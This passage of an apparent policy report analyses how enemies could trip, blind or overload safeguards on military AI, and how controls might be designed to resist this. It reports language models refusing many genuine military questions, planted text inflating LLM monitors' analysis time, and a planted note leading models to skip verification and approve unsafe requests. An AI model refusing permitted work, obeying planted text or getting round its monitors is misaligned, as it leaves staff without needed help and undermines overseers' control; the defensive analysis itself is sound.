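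Some newer monitors are language models. Before an agent acts, the monitor reads what the agent has seen, writes an analysis and then allows or blocks the action. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that text planted in material the agent reads can make such a monitor write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. In the worst case, a check took 148 times as long, which would turn a two-second check into one of almost five minutes. If several agents share a monitor, one document can delay them all.

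A time limit on the analysis does not solve the problem, because the designer must still choose whether the system then lets the action go ahead unchecked or blocks it, which gives the enemy the stop it wanted. Zhou and colleagues also found that more capable monitors did not necessarily help. Some took even longer because they followed the planted structure more faithfully.

### How often models refuse military work

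Language models also refuse military requests when no enemy is involved. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked US Army veterans to write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe, then put them to 31 public models. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 per cent and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 54.6 per cent.

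One version of the model Grok refused 41.6 per cent of the questions when set to answer at once and 83.3 per cent when set to reason first. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5 per cent and returned blank answers to another 12.8 per cent, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to separate filters.

The questions were meant to provoke refusals, so the rates do not show how often models would refuse in routine work. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and has a commercial interest in showing that general ones are unsuitable. But its own models had mixed results, and one that it had tuned for military work refused 96.7 per cent of the questions.

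A second test gave almost the opposite result. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 models. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions, and most refused none. The researchers had screened out violent wording, and a question that only requires picking A, B or C is unlikely to trigger a refusal.

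| | FitzGerald and colleagues | Johns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 221 open questions, chosen as likely to be refused | 519 multiple-choice questions, with violent wording removed |
| Refusals across all models | 25.8–98.2% | 0–1.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 1.3% |

The real refusal rate for staff work is presumably between the two, and it will differ between a logistics office and a targeting cell. The few refusals Johns and colleagues saw tended to concern matters with serious consequences, such as when troops may engage or how they must treat detainees. Neither test included planted text. But if a model already refuses many genuine questions about weapons and tactics, an enemy's document may not need to look unusual to set off a refusal.

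### How widely armed forces use these models

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, in December 2025. By 22 September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Before the current administration took office, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. Soon after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than the 1.7 million total. The officials may have counted users differently.

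The portal began with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added a military version of ChatGPT for controlled but unclassified information, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). The same expansion, also covered in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), added Grok. Much of the work on the portal is office work, but officials told Harper's publication that they would extend the most capable models to secret and top-secret networks, and that staff had already built 100,000 agents.

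The use of language models in targeting is harder to measure. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, a battlefield-management program that staffs also use for targeting (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps made it available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven combines several kinds of AI, so the number of users does not measure how many rely on a language model in it.

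### What a classified network changes

None of these studies documents an enemy stalling a military language model in wartime, but as laboratory studies they cannot rule it out. A victim might not recognise such an attack, because refusals are common and, as Shafran and colleagues point out, nobody can fact-check a refusal as they could a wrong answer. If 500,000 people each made ten requests a day and the models wrongly refused one in a thousand, there would be 5,000 false refusals a day, and a few dozen caused by an enemy would be hard to notice among them.

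A classified network is much harder to reach than a robot's microphone, because the public can't add documents to it and an enemy can't speak to it from nearby. But intelligence staff deliberately bring enemy material onto such networks, including captured papers, intercepted messages and social media posts. An enemy who expects this material to be captured or intercepted could plant text in it.

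An enemy outside a secret network would not see the system's answers, whereas Shafran and colleagues' attacker could see every answer and adjust the document. The enemy could practise on the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, but the military versions may have different rules and filters. Shafran and colleagues' documents worked poorly when moved from one model to another, which suggests that such differences matter. Cruder texts, like those of Suo and colleagues, need no feedback from the system, but they are easier for a reader to spot.

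The damage would usually be smaller too. A household robot that halts has nobody to overrule it, but an analyst, like the planner in the imagined sortie, can work around a refusal. Doing so takes minutes, a delay that matters more to a cell choosing targets during a battle than to an office writing next month's plan. But the analyst has to know that something is missing. If a program summarises two hundred reports and leaves out the one that set off a refusal, the enemy has hidden that report from the analyst. An agent working unsupervised overnight could leave the gap until morning or pass it on to other agents.

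The household results would apply most directly to a military robot that takes spoken orders within earshot of enemy troops. A supply robot that fed background sound directly into one of the tested models would probably have the same weakness, at least until its designers isolated the model from that sound. The results apply less directly to weapons, since the Pentagon is not publicly known to use a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

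## Can an enemy blind the monitors or make operators stop trusting them?

When a false alert halts a robot, its owner at least knows that something is wrong. An enemy can sometimes do more harm by leaving the AI running and defeating its monitor or the people who answer the monitor's alarms.

| What the enemy does | What operators notice | The damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off the monitor's sensors or link | Missing data, if the system reports it | The AI stops, or it runs unwatched |
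| Feeds the monitor a false picture that looks consistent | Nothing unusual | Harm builds up until its physical effects show |
| Causes false alarms over and over | Alarms that they learn to dismiss | A real danger gets no response |
| Gives human reviewers more cases than they can check | A growing queue, or hurried checks | Wrong approvals, or attacks that come too late |

The best public evidence on blinded monitors comes from industrial cases at a sewage system, a uranium plant and a refinery. None involved military AI, but in each, people relied on automatic equipment to warn them or to stop a dangerous process.

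### Alarms that never arrive

A monitor that loses its sensor or its link has no data to check, and the system keeps running unmonitored unless the designers made missing data trigger a response. An alarm that sends a message only when something goes wrong is especially easy to silence, because the operator can't tell a dead link from a healthy machine.

A similar case occurred in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents* (Hemsley and Fisher, 2018) describes how pumps in the council's new wastewater system began to malfunction and alarms did not go off as expected. Staff could easily have blamed the early faults on the system being new. Over three months, a man the council had refused to hire took control of some 150 pumping stations and released more than 265,000 gallons (a million litres) of raw sewage into parks and waterways.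 An engineer discovered the interference by examining the radio signals directly.

### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, hostile software that came to light in 2010, probably targeted Natanz, the plant where Iran enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. According to Hemsley and Fisher, it sabotaged the programs that ran the plant's equipment and also changed the data that reached the operators' screens, "making everything seem fine". It was an integrity attack on both the machines and the people watching them, because operators who trusted their screens had no reason to stop anything.

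Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how much damage Stuxnet did. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that they had broken. Its assessment was preliminary. Others believe that Stuxnet damaged as many as a fifth of Iran's centrifuges.

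These centrifuges often broke anyway, though usually at a lower rate, so each failure had an innocent explanation. A drone fleet that regularly loses aircraft to jamming, bad weather and worn parts would give an enemy similar cover.

The plant's equipment and its displays went wrong together because the displays relied on data from the controllers that Stuxnet had altered. This is a common-cause failure, and extra screens fed by the same controllers would have shown the same false readings. Al-Eryani's theorem on corrupted measurements shows more generally that reliable monitoring depends on how many channels the enemy cannot reach.

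Specialists differ on who could repeat such an attack. Hemsley and Fisher conclude that a well-financed, sophisticated attacker can probably get into any system it wants. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) argues that copycats would not need the resources of a state. But Stuxnet acted only when it found one precise combination of software and equipment, which suggests that its makers knew the plant in detail. An enemy would find it harder to learn this much about a drone whose software changes every few weeks than about an air-defence site that uses the same equipment for years.

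### The safety controllers at a Saudi refinery

In 2017, attackers targeted a control layer with the *Triton* malware: the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These are separate computers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh, but Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) say in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, written for the Pentagon, that nobody has confidently identified the victim.

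The attackers apparently wanted the safety system to fail when the plant needed it. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes software meant to make such systems stop working or work unsafely, and attributes it to a Russian government research institute. With its safety controllers disabled, the plant could have kept running through a fault that would normally have shut it down, endangering lives.

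Instead, the attackers set off the safeguard they were trying to disable. On 2 June, an early version of the malware accidentally shut down one controller and halted the refinery for a week. Engineers from the controller's manufacturer blamed a mechanical failure, so the attackers kept their access for another two months. On 4 August, six controllers shut down and the refinery was idle for ten days. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems low for a large refinery.

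The August shutdown was probably an accident too. Idaho National Laboratory writes that the attackers triggered the malware and caused the shutdown, but it also reports that the controllers stopped because a check between their redundant processors failed. The FBI blames bugs in the malware. The attempt to reprogram the controllers had set off a safeguard built into them.

People missed several earlier signs. While the attackers were altering the controllers, operators saw safety alarms on their screens and dismissed them, because the plant's procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 signs that preceded the August shutdown and judges that staff had a good chance of noticing 14. That count benefits from hindsight, since the analysts knew what to look for. But Jeffries and colleagues also conclude that the company called in cybersecurity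 specialists only after repeated failures.

The investigation exposed the intruders, but according to the FBI, they got into a file server again after the August attack to find out how the plant had responded. A force that investigates a forced stop should therefore expect the enemy to want a copy of the findings.

### Alarms that people stop answering

An enemy can also defeat a monitor that works perfectly by getting its operators to stop acting on its alarms. Burglars have long done this by setting off an alarm repeatedly until the guards assume it is faulty. In the 1966 film *How to Steal a Million*, a thief does this in a museum until the guards switch the alarm off. Egypt used the same tactic in 1973, when it repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises. When troops gathered there again that October, Israeli military intelligence assumed it was another exercise until shortly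 before Egypt attacked.

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the *cry-wolf effect*. Much of the research concerns weather warnings. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports a controlled experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a cold night. A computer aid advised some of them. It recommended salting 45 times to one group, with 29 false alarms, and 56 times to another, with 38 false alarms. The second group trusted the warnings less and was less likely to follow the advice.

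The effect was moderate, but it came from a rise in the share of false alarms of only four percentage points, from 64 to 68 per cent. The more cautious setting produced eleven more recommendations, only two of them correct. The experiment doesn't show what happens when false alarms become far more common, as an enemy would want. Its participants also knew that no real road was at stake.

Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, using casualties from 1986 onwards. It found strong statistical evidence that a higher recent local rate increased deaths and injuries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found that a county's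 actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people in the south-eastern United States took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, while Lim and colleagues looked at whether people took protective action. Lim and colleagues also found that residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and that residents' impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. People can hardly lose trust over false alarms they don't know about. Drone operators usually find out within minutes that an alarm was false, so they may lose trust faster than the public does.

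But professional operators do not always react this way. In a sample of 495 air traffic control alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths, 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or reacting more slowly. They could see the traffic for themselves and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A drone operator whose only evidence of a fault is the alarm cannot check it independently.

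People who lose trust in an alarm can also be slower to act on it. A warning siren in the American town of Carnation had repeatedly gone off by mistake, and a resident told Nautilus that at the next alarm she would wait and try to work out whether it was real. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) concludes that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at getting people to act early. It also notes that agencies that issue warnings can limit the loss of trust by being open.

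### When ignoring the alarm makes sense

Operators may stop responding even if they never get tired or careless. Suppose that responding to an alarm means ending a mission, at a cost of C, while ignoring a real fault means losing a drone worth L. If a share p of the alarms are real, responding is worthwhile when

pL > C

Suppose that responding to an alarm means giving up one mission, and that a drone is worth 20 missions. Responding is then worthwhile as long as more than 5 per cent of the alarms are real. If the monitor gives ten alarms a month and two are real, the rate is 20 per cent, so the operators should respond to every one. They give up ten missions and save two drones, which are worth 40 missions.

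Now an enemy causes another 90 false alarms, and the share of real ones falls to 2 per cent. If the operators respond to all 100 alarms, they lose 100 missions to save the same two drones. They lose less by ignoring the monitor and losing the drones, so sensible operators will ignore it even though it still works.

The calculation counts only drones and missions. If ignoring a fault could lead to an attack on civilians, L is much higher, and the operators should tolerate many more false alarms. The enemy also has to keep causing the false alarms, which takes effort and may reveal its method. In this example, though, the enemy gains something whichever way the operators respond.

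I know of no public case in which an enemy has worn down the operators of a military AI system like this.

### Too many targets to check

People who approve targets may trust the system entirely but lack the time to check its recommendations. This can happen without enemy interference.

Witnesses told a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A Russian summary of the coverage, Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), identifies the central concern as whether the person who decides has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. If any of these is missing, approval is still formally required but no longer works as a control layer.

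The hearing shows that experts are worried, but it did not test how well reviewers perform. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the hearing's official page, lists witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but none who represented the Pentagon.

The commission also placed in its record a 2024 report by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. An Israeli intelligence officer told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each marked person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This is one of the few public figures for review time, but it comes from an anonymous source and may not be typical. The Israeli army disputed Abraham's account and said that its analysts must examine each target independently.

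During the 2026 American campaign against Iran, US Central Command used the language model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book that puts Maven's later capacity at 5,000 targets in a day.

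These numbers alone do not prove that the checks were inadequate. If each target took one person 30 minutes to check, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 21 people on duty around the clock for a day. A large headquarters can find 21 people, but 5,000 targets would require 104, who are harder to find if each must know the area, the weapons and the law. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war began. The number of reviewers and the time they spent are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual time per target.

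In March, NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that even the leaders of the House defence committees did not know what role AI was playing in the strikes.

### Overload as a tactic

An enemy could deliberately make this problem worse by giving the software more to find, most obviously with decoys, which are generally lawful ruses. If a headquarters is already overloaded, a decoy can succeed without attracting a missile, just by taking up a reviewer's time.

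Suppose a headquarters keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock, which gives it 240 hours of review a day. If the software finds 400 possible targets a day, each gets 36 minutes. An enemy then sets out decoys that add 200 more. The headquarters can cut each check to 24 minutes and accept more mistakes. It can keep to 36 minutes and leave 200 cases a day unchecked, so some real targets move away before anyone looks. Or it can let software discard the least promising cases, but software that has already misclassified a decoy as a launcher may well rank it above a real one.

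Hurried checks let wrong targets through, which is an integrity failure, while a growing queue makes justified attacks come too late, which is an availability failure. The enemy may be satisfied with either, but wrongly approving a target also puts nearby civilians in serious danger.

Whether this would work depends on how quickly reviewers can dismiss a decoy. If each takes two minutes, 200 decoys take up less than seven of the 240 hours. Only convincing decoys cause serious overload, and those cost more to make. Available accounts of the Iran campaign describe heavy workloads created by the Americans' own pace of operations. They do not describe an Iranian attempt to swamp the reviewers, but such an attempt would be hard to tell apart from the ordinary use of decoys to draw fire.

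Overload also affects trust. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for UNIDIR, warns that people who misunderstand what a system can do may rely on it too much or too little. Kane and Chaudhry write that in military AI, fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer to the model, while people learn to distrust and bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped. An enemy can exploit either habit, by building a convincing decoy that deferential reviewers will approve or by using so many decoys that reviewers may reject a real launcher.

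### Silent and visible failures

Operators notice a tripped monitor at once, because a drone comes home or a refinery stops. They may not notice a blinded one for months, and damage can build up unseen. Suppose a force flies 20 attack sorties a day. If an enemy trips a safeguard across the whole fleet and engineers take two days to fix it, the force loses 40 sorties. Suppose the enemy instead blinds a monitor that would have called off 2 per cent of the attacks for good reason. Over 60 days and 1,200 sorties, the force carries out 24 attacks that the monitor would have stopped.

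Blinding a monitor with a false picture is usually harder than tripping it. Jamming requires only a transmitter within range, while the attackers at the refinery spent months inside the company's networks and still made a mistake that gave them away. The false picture must also match everything else the operators can observe. At Natanz the screens looked normal, but Iran still had to replace broken centrifuges. A drone that strikes the wrong building leaves wreckage that someone can photograph. Staff tools leave less physical evidence, so a language model that silently omits certain reports might go unnoticed for longer than a misdirected drone.

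Whether an enemy should trip a safeguard or blind it also depends on timing. An enemy who needs a convoy to cross a bridge tonight, and doesn't mind being noticed tomorrow, is better off tripping it. Blinding it makes more sense if the enemy can wait and would gain more from months of the defender's bad decisions than from one day of disruption.

A visible stop helps the defender only if someone finds out what caused it. At the refinery, everyone knew in June that a safety controller had shut down, but the engineers settled on the wrong cause and the attackers stayed in the system. A force whose drones turn back every day because of jamming has even less reason to investigate another return. If stops become frequent enough, a commander may switch the monitor off, and the enemy will have removed it without breaking into anything. The commander at least knows the monitor is off and can order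 other checks, whereas operators whose monitor has been blinded keep relying on it.

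## How can controls be built so that tripping them gains an enemy little?

In peacetime, too, people may switch off a control that interrupts too often. The US Air Force faced this risk when it gave its fighters an automatic control that pilots could turn off.

### A control that fighter pilots leave on

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. Preventing crashes, the system's purpose, comes last. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, the system does nothing unless there is clearly a danger and taking over would clearly help. Pilots who kept getting unwanted "fly-ups" would turn it off and lose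 its protection.

The designers therefore needed to know when a pilot stops regarding a takeover as a nuisance. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Earlier systems had judged nuisance by height above the ground, but these tests measured time. The *nuisance budget* is the time between the moment a takeover stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground.

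Suppose the system has 1.5 seconds in which to act and the aircraft is descending at 150 metres per second. That gives it a margin of 225 metres of height. If its estimate of height above the terrain could be wrong by 75 metres, it loses a third of that margin. If the possible error is 300 metres, which is more than the whole margin, the system must either interrupt pilots too early or risk acting too late. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), so in principle an enemy could reduce this margin by degrading the system's position data.

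The recovery is a wings-level pull-up at five times the force of gravity, much like the one pilots learn to fly. Because the pull-up is so sharp, it can start late. Two arrows on the pilot's display also move toward each other as the aircraft nears the trigger, so the takeover rarely surprises the pilot. When Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, the main reason they gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. The researchers also saw a risk that the arrows might tempt pilots to fly closer to the ground.

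Ordinary squadrons took longer to trust the system. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises a study of about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018. In the first year, trust was moderate at best because early errors had left pilots uncertain, and some units flew with the system off. Trust rose as a video of a student pilot's rescue went round the squadrons. By the third year it was very high, even though pilots had begun to complain in the second year of a new kind of nuisance for which engineers were still preparing a fix. Pilots will apparently tolerate some unwanted activations if they have seen the system work and understand why it misfires.

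AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the higher figure may include one more rescue. The FAA project reports no F-16 crashes of this kind since the system's introduction, presumably among aircraft that carry it.

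Unwanted activations are much harder to count. Lyons gives "activation rates" of roughly 10, 20 and 34 per cent for the three years but does not define them. The rates may be the share of pilots who had experienced a takeover, wanted or not. The record is good evidence that the system saves lives and that pilots accept it, but it does not show how many needless interruptions there are for each rescue.

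Other forces are adopting Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that two types of Navy jet would get it. Taiwan asked the United States to speed up Taiwan's version after an F-16 crashed into the sea in January, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

Doing nothing when unsure does not suit every control. In an F-16 it leaves the pilot no worse off than before the system existed, but in a monitor that protects civilians from a weapon, it lets the attack go ahead. Designers can copy the Air Force's ranking for controls that protect the vehicle itself, such as the obstacle brake on a supply truck. If a control protects other people, designers can't just have it do nothing when unsure, so they have to make each stop less disruptive to the mission.

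### Fallbacks that keep part of the mission going

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes filters that correct a vehicle's commands while it continues its task from supervisors that end the task and bring the vehicle to a safe state. It finds that designers mostly use supervisors to handle internal faults, such as a failed sensor. An enemy who can imitate an internal fault may therefore be able to trigger the vehicle's most drastic response.

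*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tested a new monitor that protects the mission as well as the vehicle. A simulated car had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget, while a faulty planner issued bad commands. The monitor predicted several steps ahead and blocked any command that would lead to a crash or make the mission impossible to complete. A fallback then slowed the car and kept it in its lane.

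| What the monitor checks | Missions completed | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no monitor) | 44% | 0 |
| Whether the car is breaking a mission rule now | 44% | 30.3 |
| Future driving risk | 48% | 2.8 |
| Driving risk, with a collision-avoidance method called ORCA | 40% | 49.6 |
| Driving risk, with a standard runtime assurance design | 44% | 1.4 |
| Future driving risk and future mission progress | 73% | 5.4 |

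Each figure for completed missions has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so only the last monitor was clearly better than no monitor. It also cut the share of runs in which the car entered a restricted area from 31 to 15 per cent. The two monitors that intervened most often had no measurable benefit to the mission.

In drives without faults, the new monitor wrongly blocked between 1 and 11 per cent of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The paper analyses 30 failed runs. In all of them the fallback had started but could not rescue the mission, and 24 involved a breach of driving safety. A more capable fallback would probably have helped more than a more accurate monitor. The study did not test weapons or include an enemy. An enemy who wanted to force a stop would try to make a sound mission look impossible.

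A drone's fallback might keep filming with the weapon locked, or use landmarks to finish its search before flying home. But the more a fallback can do, the harder it is to verify. One that recognises landmarks and completes a search may need its own learned model, which would then need a monitor too.

### Graded responses in place of a full stop

A vehicle can also give up its abilities one at a time. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car that runs several AI models side by side to detect objects. If one model's output differs too much from the others, a voting program leaves it out and the car drives on. If the scene contains something unlike the training data, the car switches to a simpler, non-AI program that fits shapes to laser measurements. An emergency stop is the last resort, and a remote operator can step in if the car can't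 resolve the problem.

The simpler program treats rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. That may be enough to avoid hitting them, but it cannot tell a rocket launcher from a lorry. A weapon that switched to this program could keep moving but should not attack.

The same idea applies to a drone that loses satellite navigation. Suppose that its motion sensors drift by 10 metres a minute, and that it is allowed to attack only if its position error is below 100 metres but can film usefully with an error of up to 1,000 metres.

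| Time without satellite navigation | Response | What the enemy has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | The drone uses its motion sensors | Nothing |
| 10 to 100 minutes | The weapon locks and filming continues | Attacks |
| More than 100 minutes | The drone heads home | The mission |

This drone loses nothing from five minutes of jamming, which would end the mission of a drone that went home at the first sign of trouble. Half an hour of jamming would keep this drone from attacking for 20 minutes. But an enemy who fears only the weapon gets what they want once it locks, even if the camera is still running.

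A monitor that can't yet determine which of two explanations is right may not have to choose at once. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that keep a vehicle on a path suited to both possibilities until the evidence shows which is right. For example, a car beside a driver who may cut in can hold a speed that lets it either brake or carry on. A drone with two conflicting estimates of its position could likewise fly a course that stays inside its permitted area under both. This works only for possibilities the designers thought of, and only while such a course exists.

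Graded responses also take longer to test. A system that either runs or stops has two transitions to test, while one with four levels has twelve, and an enemy can look for a weakness in any of them. Aslam and colleagues' car must carry enough computing power to run several models at once, which is harder on a small drone.

### Resuming when the trigger clears

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is on a safe path, according to Air Combat Command. Many drones that turn for home when they lose their link could similarly return control to the operator if the link came back.

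The drone in the earlier example turned back after three minutes of jamming and lost two hours of surveillance. If it instead resumed its search when the link returned, it would lose only about three minutes. To deny the whole two hours, the enemy would have to jam for most of that time, which would give the defenders far longer to find the jammer.

A system that resumes instantly can keep switching back and forth. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a plan for bringing Auto GCAS to small civil aircraft, lists handing control back after a notice and a delay as one option for the end of a recovery. A drone could likewise wait until its link had been steady for two minutes before resuming. It would then lose five minutes to each three-minute burst of jamming instead of three, still far less than two hours.

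Permission to attack should not return automatically when the signal does, because the operator first needs to see what has changed on the ground. Signs of tampering should not clear by themselves either. The Saudi refinery restarted after its first shutdown while the attackers were still inside its network. A control that resumes by itself should therefore record every trigger, so that someone can investigate a pattern that no single interruption would reveal.

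### Evidence that the enemy cannot reach

In Xia's power-grid study, a monitor's approval proved little when the monitor shared its data with the program it was checking. Using meters the attacker could not reach cut unsafe approvals from 95 to about 3 per cent, though the improvement depended heavily on how the monitor used them.

One version compared readings from four meters with its existing estimate of the grid and raised an alarm if they disagreed. It still approved 58 per cent of unsafe requests, because the attacker kept each discrepancy small enough to pass for ordinary meter error. The successful version used the voltage that each meter reported instead of the estimated voltage. It added the rise that the request would cause and checked whether the total stayed within the limit.

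Blending the meters into the estimate also worked less well than the direct check. When both methods were set to reject about the same share of safe requests, blending let through 32 per cent of unsafe ones and the direct check let through 8 per cent. Similarly, if a false satellite signal puts a drone 1,000 metres from its true position and a landmark puts it in the right place, averaging the two leaves it 500 metres off. To remove the whole error, the drone must be able to discard the satellite position and use the one from the landmark.

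The enemy must also be unable to influence where the monitor checks. Unsafe approvals rose from 3 to 15 per cent when the monitor chose the meters where the falsified estimate showed the highest voltage, because the attacker could make the dangerous spot look harmless. The monitor did better when it chose the places that the request would affect most.

Evidence that an enemy cannot influence may still contain the same accidental error as the system it is used to check. Some of the grid's records listed equipment under the wrong one of its three electrical phases, and the monitor used the same records to interpret the meters. With these errors, even the strictest version of the monitor approved 12 per cent of unsafe requests. A drone that checks its position against landmarks has a similar weakness if its route and its landmarks come from the same faulty map.

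Xia's study involved no weapons, and its meters take minutes to read, which is too slow for a drone in flight. A camera can compare the ground with a map much faster, but it adds weight and works poorly in fog, in darkness and over open water. The direct check almost never rejects a request far from the limit, so designers could use it only for requests near the limit. The number of independent sources a monitor needs depends on how many the enemy can corrupt. Al-Eryani's theorem gives the required number for one type of system.

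### Commands that carry proof of approval

A digital signature lets a weapon check who sent a command, and a counter or time stamp inside the signed message lets it reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

Xia tested a stricter arrangement in the same simulated grid. A checker issued each token for one exact command, based on specific evidence, and the grid refused any command without a matching token. A simple program that never consulted the checker had caused 72 violations when tokens were optional. When tokens were compulsory, the grid rejected every command the program sent, so it caused no violations but also got nothing done.

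Language models behaved differently, with Claude Haiku 5.5 choosing to consult the checker in 93 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Making the checker compulsory did not measurably reduce their violations, and it may have lowered their useful work by a few percentage points. But when Xia gave the models meters to read instead of a ready-made checker, a planted note saying that verification was unnecessary led two of three models to approve unsafe requests. A checker outside the models removed every violation the note had caused. An outside checker does not depend on how a model interprets what it reads, unlike the written rules that failed to protect the household robot.

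Compulsory tokens give an enemy a new target, because blocking the checker blocks every command that needs a token. A force could require tokens for dangerous steps, such as arming a weapon, but let the vehicle keep flying or return without them.

Stop commands need limits on how many vehicles they can disable. Checking the sender would not have stopped the Viasat attack, because the commands came from inside the company's own network. If every vehicle has its own key, a thief with one key can stop only one vehicle. A force can also require a second person to approve any order that disables more than, say, five vehicles an hour. But in a real emergency, such as a software update that makes drones attack the wrong targets, that rule would also slow down operators trying to stop the fleet.

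### Variety across a fleet

A fleet that runs several versions of its software is harder to stop with a single trick. Suppose an enemy has a 30 per cent chance of finding a trick that works against a given version. If every drone runs the same version, the enemy has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the whole fleet, but if the fleet is split among four versions with independent weaknesses, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

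However, the chance that the enemy can stop at least one group of 25 rises to 76 per cent, and the average number of drones stopped is still 30. Variety mainly protects against having all the drones stopped at once. It lowers the average only if the enemy has to split limited effort between the versions, which is likely when each trick takes months of work.

In practice, different versions rarely fail independently. Xia cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Models trained on similar data may also share weaknesses. If a pattern fools most of them, a vote between models, like the one in Aslam and colleagues' car, makes matters worse because it removes the one that was right. But the blocking documents that Shafran and colleagues made for one language model worked poorly on others, so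 some attacks do depend on the exact model.

Separate software for each group is expensive, because every version needs its own testing, training and repairs. A cheaper option is to vary settings, such as how long each drone waits before treating its link as lost. An enemy could not then rely on one length of jamming to turn back every drone, though it could still jam for longer. Nearby pilots and air defence crews would also need to know more than one pattern of behaviour.

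### Limits on how often a control may interrupt

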